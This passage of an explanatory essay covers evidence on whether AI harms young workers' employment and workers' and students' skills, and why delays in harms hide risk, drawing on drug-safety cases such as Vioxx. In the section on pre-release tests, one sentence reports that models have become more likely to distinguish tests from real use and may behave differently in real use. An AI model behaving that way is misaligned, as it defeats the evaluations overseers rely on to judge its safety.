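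A more serious problem for the payroll study is that ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average American firm, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large official survey. In the payroll data, youth employment growth from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance.

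The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Their results differed most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey counts immigrants may explain part of the difference, and some junior jobs may have moved to small firms outside the payroll sample. Applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country would therefore be a mistake.

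### Other possible causes

Most occupations exposed to AI are office jobs, and many require a degree, so anything else that hurt such jobs after 2022 could produce a similar gap. Young people's position in the labour market in rich countries began to deteriorate before large language models became popular, according to the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adding them to an equation for employment growth. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

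| What the equation allows for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed and, like some other economists, suggest rising interest rates as an alternative. The US Federal Reserve began increasing rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and allowing for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries,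 so they may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, points out that the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs rose above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5 per cent in 2022 and 1.9 per cent in 2026. In the American data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and was back to its earlier level by November 2022. It then fell roughly another 17 points. If firms had only been reversing a hiring boom, the decline should have stopped at the earlier level, although some firms may have overshot.

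The gap was essentially unchanged when the economists left out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. This is also evidence against a 2022 tax change as the cause. The change stopped American firms from deducting the full cost of software development immediately, which should have hurt technology firms most.

Remote work could also reduce the hiring of young workers, because it makes junior staff harder to train and their work easier to outsource. Yet young workers' employment also weakened in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The economists Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly reduced the link between AI and young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely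 as they could with their own data and still found a link, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These possibilities are hard to separate with the data, because graduates never make up more than 35 per cent of workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations. The pattern also appears in occupations with few graduates, so poor pandemic schooling among graduates probably doesn't explain all of it.

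The most direct evidence of AI's role comes from data on how people use it. The Anthropic index separates conversations in which Claude does a task for someone (automation) from those in which it helps them do it. In a regression that included both kinds of use and overall use, an automation score one standard deviation higher went with 9.8 points less employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25. This association weakened with age. The score for helping had no clear association with employment growth for young workers, but went with 2.4 points more growth for workers in their forties. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

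Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), at France's statistics office, add that employment in computer programming has been falling in both France and the United States while the value the industry produces has been rising. A slump in demand would normally lower both. AI therefore likely accounts for some of the gap, but the evidence is consistent with anything from a small part to nearly all of it.

### Will the harm last?

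Research on recessions suggests that entering a weak job market can lower earnings for years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz tracked Canadian college graduates using matched university and employer records. Those who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 per cent less than those who graduated in better times. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If it shrinks in a straight line, the loss averages 4.5 per cent over the ten years, so a graduate whose pay would otherwise be constant loses nearly half a year's earnings.

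Kahn found longer-lasting losses in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010), a study of American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered their starting wages by 6 to 7 per cent, and their wages were still about 2.5 per cent lower 15 years later.

These results may understate the harm from AI. The Canadian graduates recovered partly by moving to better employers once those employers were hiring again. Young workers may not be able to do the same if firms no longer need junior analysts. But the results could also overstate the harm, because nearly every kind of employer cuts back in a recession, whereas young Americans have recently found more work in occupations less exposed to AI. Their total employment in the payroll sample fell by only 1.9 per cent.

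Researchers could start to distinguish a delay from a lasting loss by following the same people as they age. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT appeared was 27 or 28 in June 2026. If firms only postponed hiring these people, any gap among workers aged 26 to 30 should close over the next few years. If the gap instead moves to older age groups as they age, they have probably been kept out of the occupation permanently. So far, the estimated gap among workers aged 26 to 30 is 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. In the larger sample of firms present since 2021, it is 7.4 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

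Knowing what the missing entrants are doing would also help. A history graduate who became an electrician instead of a marketing assistant may earn more at 35 as a result, while one who took a series of temporary jobs may not. A payroll company's records don't cover people who no longer work for its clients. Researchers could use tax records to follow them and to compare, at the same age, people who turned 22 in 2018 with people who turned 22 in 2023, much as analysts compare mortgage vintages. The most convincing sign of lasting harm would be lower earnings at 30 among people who had wanted to enter exposed occupations, even after overall hiring had recovered.

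Even a temporary fall in hiring could do damage if it lasts long enough. Firms that train few juniors now will have fewer experienced staff to promote in ten years, and training replacements takes time.

### Reading the signal

The payroll gap can give students an early warning, although it was measured too late to help graduates who could not find a job in 2023. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2025, just after the first version of the study, will graduate in 2029. She has several years to change her plans, but she has to guess which occupations will be safe by then. A government could probably subsidise traineeships before she graduates, although nobody has tested whether this would make up for jobs lost to AI.

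Publication has been much quicker than it was for robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues released results for June 2026 in August and update a public set of indicators every month. Outsiders can download the results by occupation but not the payroll records behind them. The evidence of causation is weaker than Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on robots, and the Canadian figures show that hiring can fall for young people everywhere.

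The economists publish the gap but do not say at what level anyone should act. Statistics Canada comes closer to having a threshold, since it asked whether hiring rates were "generally within historical ranges". But its data go back to 2006, and if the range includes the 2009 recession and the pandemic, hiring could fall a long way before it counted as unusual.

Economists have set a threshold in advance for recessions. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it as a trigger for automatic payments to households, to avoid months of debate over whether a recession had begun. In summer 2024 the rule signaled a recession, but none followed.

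A similar rule for young workers could give false alarms. Suppose it gave a warning whenever their employment in exposed occupations fell 10 points relative to other occupations within three years. It would have given one by November 2022, as the pandemic boom faded, before anyone could have lost a job to ChatGPT. Measuring the fall from the 2018–2019 level would have avoided that false alarm but delayed the warning.

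## AI assistance and the loss of skills

Young people who do find jobs may learn less from them if AI does much of the work, and their experienced colleagues may get worse at things they used to do well. This harm is easy to miss because the work they hand in often improves.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor finds 70 of every 100 errors in a set of accounts by herself and 80 with AI. Two years later, she finds 90 with AI but only 55 without it. Her employer sees the improvement from 80 to 90, but nobody notices the fall from 70 to 55 unless someone tests her without AI.

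A natural indicator is therefore how well people do a task without AI, tested at intervals on work of similar difficulty. The gap between their performance with and without AI is less useful because it also widens when the software improves. The auditor's gap grew by 25 points, but only 15 of those came from her decline.

Researchers can detect an expert's loss of skill by comparing her scores with her earlier ones, but they have to compare beginners who use AI with beginners who don't. A beginner's scores may rise every year even though he is learning much less than he would have without AI.

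### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the rate is a better-tested proxy than most.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. For a trial, the centres switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations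 at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for nearly 28 years on average.

The doctors' detection rate was 28.4 per cent before they had any AI, and 25.3 per cent on later days when the software was on. Comparing those days only with the other days in the same months would suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, and would miss the fall from the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the comparison group had got used to having help. Instagram's holdout group had a similar weakness, since product changes could affect people who did not receive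 them.

The main objection is that the study compares two periods and has no centres without AI to show what else changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the new patients had fewer growths to find, the detection rate would have fallen even without any loss of skill among the doctors.

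The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and AI exposure was still associated with a decline of about the same size. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was missing from the records of more than a third. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The rate fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7 per cent, as one would expect if that centre had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

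It would have helped a great deal to have a few similar centres without AI for comparison. The study of Facebook's rollout could use colleges that did not yet have Facebook in this way.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

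| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high at the end as at the start, with a 95 per cent range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that range, so a lasting decline of that size is unlikely here, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain arose mainly because the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did few of the final examinations. The inexperienced group had also gained about 17 months of practice by then, which could hide a small loss of skill.

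Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect help may look less carefully, then start looking carefully again once they stop using AI. That also seems more plausible than experienced doctors forgetting within three months what an adenoma looks like. Reduced attention would still be bad for patients whose doctor had no AI that day, but it would be fairly easy to reverse.

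There is little evidence for or against deskilling among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Better practice, worse exams

Experiments on students are more convincing because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested it on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints without giving away the answer, and some without AI. Then everyone took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse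 on tests* gives the results for both chatbots, compared with students who had no AI:

| Chatbot | Correct answers in practice | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% higher | No different |

Practice scores were therefore a misleading measure of learning. A teacher who relied on them would have thought both groups with AI were far ahead of the students working alone, when one group had learned less than those students and the other about the same. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

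*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports less clear evidence of the same pattern, from a smaller experiment with university students learning to write mathematical proofs. Researchers gave 75 students early access to AI support and made 78 others wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm exam without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the 95 per cent range runs from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher, so early access may have made no difference to exam scores.

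The way people practise can look the same whether they are learning or not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) looked for signs of AI use in competitive programmers' online practice, such as more solutions that worked first time and fewer rapid attempts to fix a bug. Among recent entrants who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards these signs tended to do better in the contest. This does not show that AI improved their skills. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds probably removed people who had let AI do their practice for them. An employer that tested only the staff it had promoted could be misled in the same way.

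### Why the tutoring trials disagree

Four large randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutoring in ordinary teaching. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers maths lessons in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers remedial maths in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested an assistant at the University of Maryland. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), teachers could design their own tools.

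| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee | 18 schools | Optional help during compulsory practice | +0.06 to +0.08 on a maths test |
| 19 universities | 7,200 | Tools each instructor designed for the course | +0.26 to +0.32 on exams without AI |
| Maryland | 2,379 | Optional assistant on the course website | −0.29 to −0.37 on final grades |

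The students in Sierra Leone had little chance to let AI do their work. Teachers introduced each topic, set the questions and led a discussion afterwards. Students asked for direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations, and Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave direct solutions in about 2 per cent of its messages. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to run the tests. Students who were already good at maths gained the most, so the lessons may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

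In Tennessee, the tutor also withheld answers, but students mostly ignored it. The typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and consulted it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from the same practice software without AI. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what the tutor does for students who use it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district. AI help made the next answer more likely to be right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

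The Maryland result is the hardest to believe at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of students who were offered the assistant ever used it, and that about 40 per cent of those had a single session. If it had harmed only its users, the average harm to each of them would have to be

0.29/0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations,

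enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent. A few sessions with a chatbot are unlikely to do that.

The offer could have affected students who did not use the assistant, for example by encouraging them to use other chatbots. Students in classes offered the assistant did take part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. But the university assigned the assistant to 15 of 30 instructors, and final grades depend partly on how strictly an instructor marks, so a few strict markers in one group could account for some of the difference. The estimate for all courses, −0.29, was also not statistically significant.

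Li and colleagues avoided the marking problem by using raw scores on assessments that AI could not help with, mostly supervised exams on paper. They also compared each class with earlier years of the same course under the same instructor. The instructors had volunteered, and most taught applied science or maths, so the result may not hold in subjects such as history or where universities require instructors to use AI.

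AI doesn't usually reduce learning in experiments. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. In its own experiment, access to AI also raised test scores, though the gain faded. The students with AI did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so asking people whether they are learning is a poor substitute for testing them.

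### Which uses preserve learning?

The best-supported precaution is to make students do the thinking before the AI gives an answer. The study in Turkey directly compared two chatbot designs. Students whose chatbot gave only hints did as well on the test as those without AI, while students who could get answers did worse. In the trial across 19 universities, most instructors also required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning first, but Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which features of the tools helped.

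The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to tutor mode at the end of term. About 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on their own work. Even if the assistant did not cause the fall in grades, few students used it in a way likely to teach them much.

An AI tutor has to do more than withhold answers to improve learning. The Turkish students who got hints from AI learned no more than those without AI, and most pupils in Tennessee seldom turned to the tutor when they made a mistake. The results from Sierra Leone suggest that a teacher can get pupils to use the tutor by making it part of the lesson.

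### Are the lost skills worth keeping?

Many people can no longer do long division, and calculators have made this a small loss. By a similar argument, if doctors find more growths with AI software than without it, how well they would do alone may not matter. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up this side of the debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

The argument is sound when the tool is reliable, nearly always available and easy to check. A shopper who mistypes 7 × 80 on a calculator and gets 5,600 will notice the mistake if she can roughly estimate the answer. She still needs that skill, even though she no longer needs long division. Children also learn some arithmetic because later mathematics depends on it, so a skill can be worth teaching even if adults rarely use it.

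Checking is much harder in colonoscopy, because the doctor has to notice a growth that the software has *not* marked. Suppose the software misses 10 per cent of growths and an attentive doctor misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss

0.10 × 0.30 = 3 per cent.

If the doctor becomes careless and misses 60 per cent, together they miss 6 per cent. The software is much better than the doctor in both cases, yet her decline doubles the number of growths they both miss. The real increase would probably be smaller, because growths that are hard for software to see are often hard for people to see too.

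The argument also depends on people performing better with the software than they did before they had it. In Poland, the doctors' detection rate with AI was no higher than their earlier rate without it. A hospital should establish that its doctors do better with AI before it decides that the old skill is obsolete.

### When the loss becomes hard to reverse

A single doctor who has lost a skill can usually regain it with practice. The loss becomes hard to reverse when too few people remain who can do the work unaided, check the software or teach others.

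In an imaginary region, 100 doctors can examine patients well without AI, and 10 of them retire each year. Trainees now learn only with AI, so none of them can fully replace the doctors who retire. The hospitals need 40 of these doctors to check the software and to cover for it when it fails, and after six years only 40 will remain. Training a replacement takes five years, so the hospitals have to restart training without AI within one year. In year three they still have 70 capable doctors and no obvious problem, but they are two years too late. Anyone who starts training then will qualify in year eight, when only 20 of the original doctors remain.

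Responding to a loss of skills includes the time it takes to train people, whereas a company can simply restore a chatbot to last month's version. A fall in junior hiring makes the problem worse, because today's juniors are the next generation of teachers. Hospitals might bring back retired doctors or recruit abroad, but recruiting would be difficult if hospitals everywhere had adopted the same software at the same time. AI might also help to teach the missing skill, as it did for students at the 19 universities, provided somebody could still tell whether it was teaching it correctly.

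None of the studies described here shows that any profession is close to this point. The Polish study covered three months of AI use, and the longest tutoring trial lasted two school years.

### Unaided performance as a warning

A fall in unaided performance shows that people have already lost skill, but it can give early warning of the later effects. An adenoma that a doctor misses today may take years to become a cancer, so doctors' unaided detection rate would fall long before cancer rates rose. It would also fall before the profession ran out of people able to teach the skill.

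The records needed to calculate it sometimes already exist. The Norwegian researchers used a national register that routinely collects colonoscopy results. But the Polish study appeared in August 2025, more than three years after its examinations ended in March 2022. Schools have exams, which are more informative if students can't use AI in them. Most offices don't test what staff can do without AI, and an employer has little reason to pay for a test while the work is improving.

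There is good causal evidence that some kinds of AI help can reduce what students learn. The evidence for experienced workers is much weaker, and the Norwegian result suggests that a fall in unaided performance may not mean a lasting loss of skill. Repeating the test after a few weeks without AI would help distinguish a lapse of attention from a lost skill.

The indicator can also stay flat when it should fall. A doctor who knows she is being tested may look more carefully than usual. Switching the software off on randomly chosen days would give a more realistic result but might expose patients to worse care, so hospitals could use recorded examinations for some of the tests.

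Testing before a wide release leaves more time to respond. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Maryland's provost asked for the trial before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students. Whatever caused the lower grades, the university could still change the default setting when it learned that hardly anyone was using the assistant as a tutor.

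## How delay distorts judgements of safety

A missed adenoma can take years to become a cancer, and a graduate who never gets a first job may not feel the full effect until she is 30. If a technology spreads quickly, most of its users have started too recently for slow harms to have appeared (an example of censoring), so it looks safer than it is.

### How much of the harm is visible?

Suppose the number of people who have ever used a product doubles every D years, and the product harms a fixed share of them L years after they start. Everyone it has harmed so far must have started at least L years ago. If N people have started by now, only N × 2^(−L/D) had started by then. Of all the harm that will eventually reach the people who have already started, the share that has appeared is therefore

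visible share = 2^(−L/D).

If D is 1 year and L is 3 years, the visible share is 2⁻³, or one eighth. A product with 8 million users had 1 million three years ago. If it harms one user in 100, it has harmed 10,000 people so far and will harm another 70,000 even if nobody else starts using it, though some of them might avoid harm by stopping now if the harm depends on continued use.

ChatGPT has grown even faster than this. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted Sam Altman's figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The first figure dates from late 2023, so for a harm that takes nearly three years to appear, at most about

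100 million/1.2 billion = 8 per cent

of present users have been exposed for long enough.

This calculation assumes that the harm takes equally long to appear in everybody and that the number of weekly users approximates the number of people who had started using ChatGPT. Many of the 2023 users may have left since, which would lower the true share of present users who started early enough. Other people used ChatGPT too rarely in 2023 to count as weekly users, which would raise it. The 1.2 billion may also include people who use only OpenAI's other products. But even if the true share were twice as large, five in six present users would have started too recently for the harm to have appeared.

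The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but ChatGPT's has lengthened. Its number of users doubled about every eight months between late 2023 and October 2025, but growth since then implies a doubling time of about 20 months. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had expected. For a real product, it is better to divide the actual number of earlier users by the current number. For a harm that takes about a year to appear, this gives 800 million/1.2 billion, or 67 per cent. The absence of visible harm is therefore fairly good evidence against harms that appear within a year, but very weak evidence against harms that take three years.

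### Rates, models and test conversations

Dividing the number of people harmed by the number of users works for harms that appear immediately, but it understates the risk of delayed harms. In the example above, 10,000 people among 8 million users is one in 800, although the true risk is one in 100. If the product then stops growing, the rate will climb to one in 100 over the next three years, and the product will seem to have become much more dangerous even though it hasn't changed. Analysts can avoid this mistake by following each year's new users as a separate group, as Demyanyk and Van Hemert did with mortgages.

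Chatbots pose a further problem that medicines mostly don't, which is that developers keep replacing the underlying model. OpenAI reached just over 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and, while at about that level, credited GPT-5.4 with record engagement. By the end of September it was promoting GPT-6 Astra. If a model harmed people only after three years, its developer would probably have withdrawn it long before the first case. The developer could then truthfully say that there was no evidence against its current model.

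The old evidence might overstate the harm the new model does, since the new model could be safer. But someone who falls ill in 2028 may have talked to half a dozen models, and researchers could not tell which ones contributed to the illness without a record of who used which version and when. Evidence about a trait that several models share, such as sycophancy, should stay useful for longer than evidence about any one model.

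Many pre-release tests of AI models cover only one conversation at a time. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in 100,000. A developer that checks 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. A person who has 1,000 conversations over two years has about a 1 per cent chance of experiencing it, so it would affect about 10,000 people among a million such users. Testing more conversations would solve this, but it would not reveal a harm that builds up gradually, such as dependence, because each conversation may be harmless on its own. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently in real use.

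### What zero harms can establish

Suppose researchers follow n people and see no cases of a particular harm. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation, provided that n is more than 30.

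If 1,000 people use a chatbot for six months and none becomes psychotic, the risk over six months could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 3.6 million people. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to follow 300,000 people and find no cases. This calculation gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety guidance nevertheless recommends it over rates of voluntary reports when a company has to state how common a side effect is.

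*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a harm, how many people they studied and for how long. If the researchers would notice only one case in ten, the rule's limit rises tenfold, to 30/n. Too short a study is a more serious problem, because adding participants does not help. A six-month trial will find no cases of a harm that takes three years to appear, even if that harm eventually reaches every participant.

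Only people whom researchers have observed for at least L years count towards n. For a product whose number of users doubles every D years, the limit is therefore

3/(N × 2^(−L/D)).

Suppose a product has 8 million users, doubles its user base every year and has no known cases of a harm that takes three years to appear. Only the 1 million people who were using it three years ago have been exposed for long enough, so by the rule of three, the risk is at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A company that counted all its users would calculate 3 in 8 million. During the product's first three years, no user has been exposed for long enough, so the rule gives no limit.

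### How long problems with medicines take to appear

The best measurements of such delays come from medicines, because regulators record when they approve a drug and when they act on a safety problem. According to MDedge, a medical news site, most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the statistical rule of three, a trial of that size cannot rule out a side effect that harms one patient in 400, even if none of its patients has it.

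Downing and colleagues (2017) tracked safety problems that emerged after approval, until February 2017, in all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. As Fricker reported for the medical news site ecancer, they found 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety communications. Within ten years of approval, 30.8 per cent of the drugs had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

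The youngest drugs had been on sale for little more than six years when the study ended, so nobody knew what would happen to them by year ten. Counting them as safe would make the ten-year figure too low. In an invented example, researchers follow 50 drugs for ten years and 50 newer ones for only five. Ten of the 100 have a safety event in the first five years, five in each group. Of the 45 older drugs that remain, 9 have one in the next five years. Simply adding these up gives 19 per cent, but the chance of an event within ten years is

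1 − (90/100) × (36/45) = 28 per cent.

This method includes each drug for as long as it was observed. The multiplication is the same as for a vintage of mortgages, and it works if newer drugs are about as risky as older ones. That assumption is doubtful for AI because the newest products differ the most from the old ones.

Censoring also affects median delays, since a short study can only find problems that appear quickly. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites older research with up to 25 years of follow-up, in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found a median delay of only 2.2 years. It reports safety actions for 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs, but most were ordinary additions to the label. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals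 affected at most 12 of the 52, or 23 per cent.

Most of these drugs were still worth having. Only 3 of the 222 that Downing and colleagues followed were withdrawn, and a warning can let doctors keep using a drug while protecting the patients most at risk. But these delays occur even though drug companies must run clinical trials before selling a drug, whereas chatbot developers can release a product to hundreds of millions of people without any.

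### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial's investigators thought naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes appeared on the Vioxx label in April 2002. In September 2004 another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx than among those on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug, which about 80 million people had taken.

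In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Jüni, Nartey and colleagues examined when the evidence against rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had become strong enough to act on. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined estimate after each one. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and patients on Vioxx had 2.30 times the heart attack risk of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was.

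They also tested the theory that Vioxx was harmless and naproxen had protected patients from heart attacks. Observational studies suggested that naproxen lowered the risk of a heart attack by about 14 per cent. If Vioxx had been harmless, patients taking it would have had about 1.2 times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen (1/0.86), but the trial found about five times as many.

One weakness of the analysis is that most of the excess came from comparisons with naproxen. The trials against placebo showed almost no difference, but they included too few heart attacks to be conclusive. Ross and colleagues (2009) later addressed this by pooling only placebo-controlled trials. By December 2000, these trials already showed that patients on Vioxx had 2.18 times the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events of patients on placebo, according to HealthDay.

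Other researchers have gone back to medical records to see how soon the risk could have been detected. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared European health records with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of voluntary reports. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records in two ways.

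| Data | When the risk was detectable |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials, pooled as results arrived | 2000 |
| European health records | Third quarter of 2000 |
| British records, comparing patients with their own past | Two years after launch (May 2001) |
| British records, comparing patients with similar patients | Three years after launch (May 2002) |
| Voluntary reports | Last quarter of 2004 |

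Voluntary reports came last because they depend on somebody suspecting the drug. *The Tell-Tale Heart* points out that a doctor was very unlikely to connect a heart attack with a painkiller. Heart attacks in older people, like depression in teenagers, are common and have many causes. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

The health records were quicker because they included prescriptions and heart attacks whether or not anyone suspected a link. But the researchers already knew which drug and illness to look for. Patadia and colleagues add that getting the data might have taken another six to twelve months, and that their method did not adjust for other differences between patients. A regulator watching thousands of drugs in 2001 would have had a harder job than the table suggests.

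Vioxx also shows that the people a drug is tested on can differ from those who later take it. The trials mostly excluded people with heart disease, but *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8 per cent of Western Australians aged 65 and over who were prescribed arthritis drugs in 2000 were also prescribed drugs for cardiovascular disease. Jüni and colleagues calculated that Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 patients in Tennessee's public insurance programme.

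The first users of a chatbot also differ from those who come later. If they are mostly adults who want help with programming, their experience is a poor guide to how the chatbot will affect a lonely 14-year-old. Early evidence can also exaggerate the harm, since the first users may be enthusiasts who use the product far more than anyone else.

The risk from Vioxx may also have depended on how long people took it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clearly higher risk only among patients who had taken it continuously for more than three months. Jüni and colleagues found similar risks in short and long trials, so the effect of duration is unsettled. If Moslemzadeh and colleagues are right, a trial lasting a few weeks could have missed the danger, just as a test of single conversations could miss dependence on a chatbot.

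### Checking the data again and again

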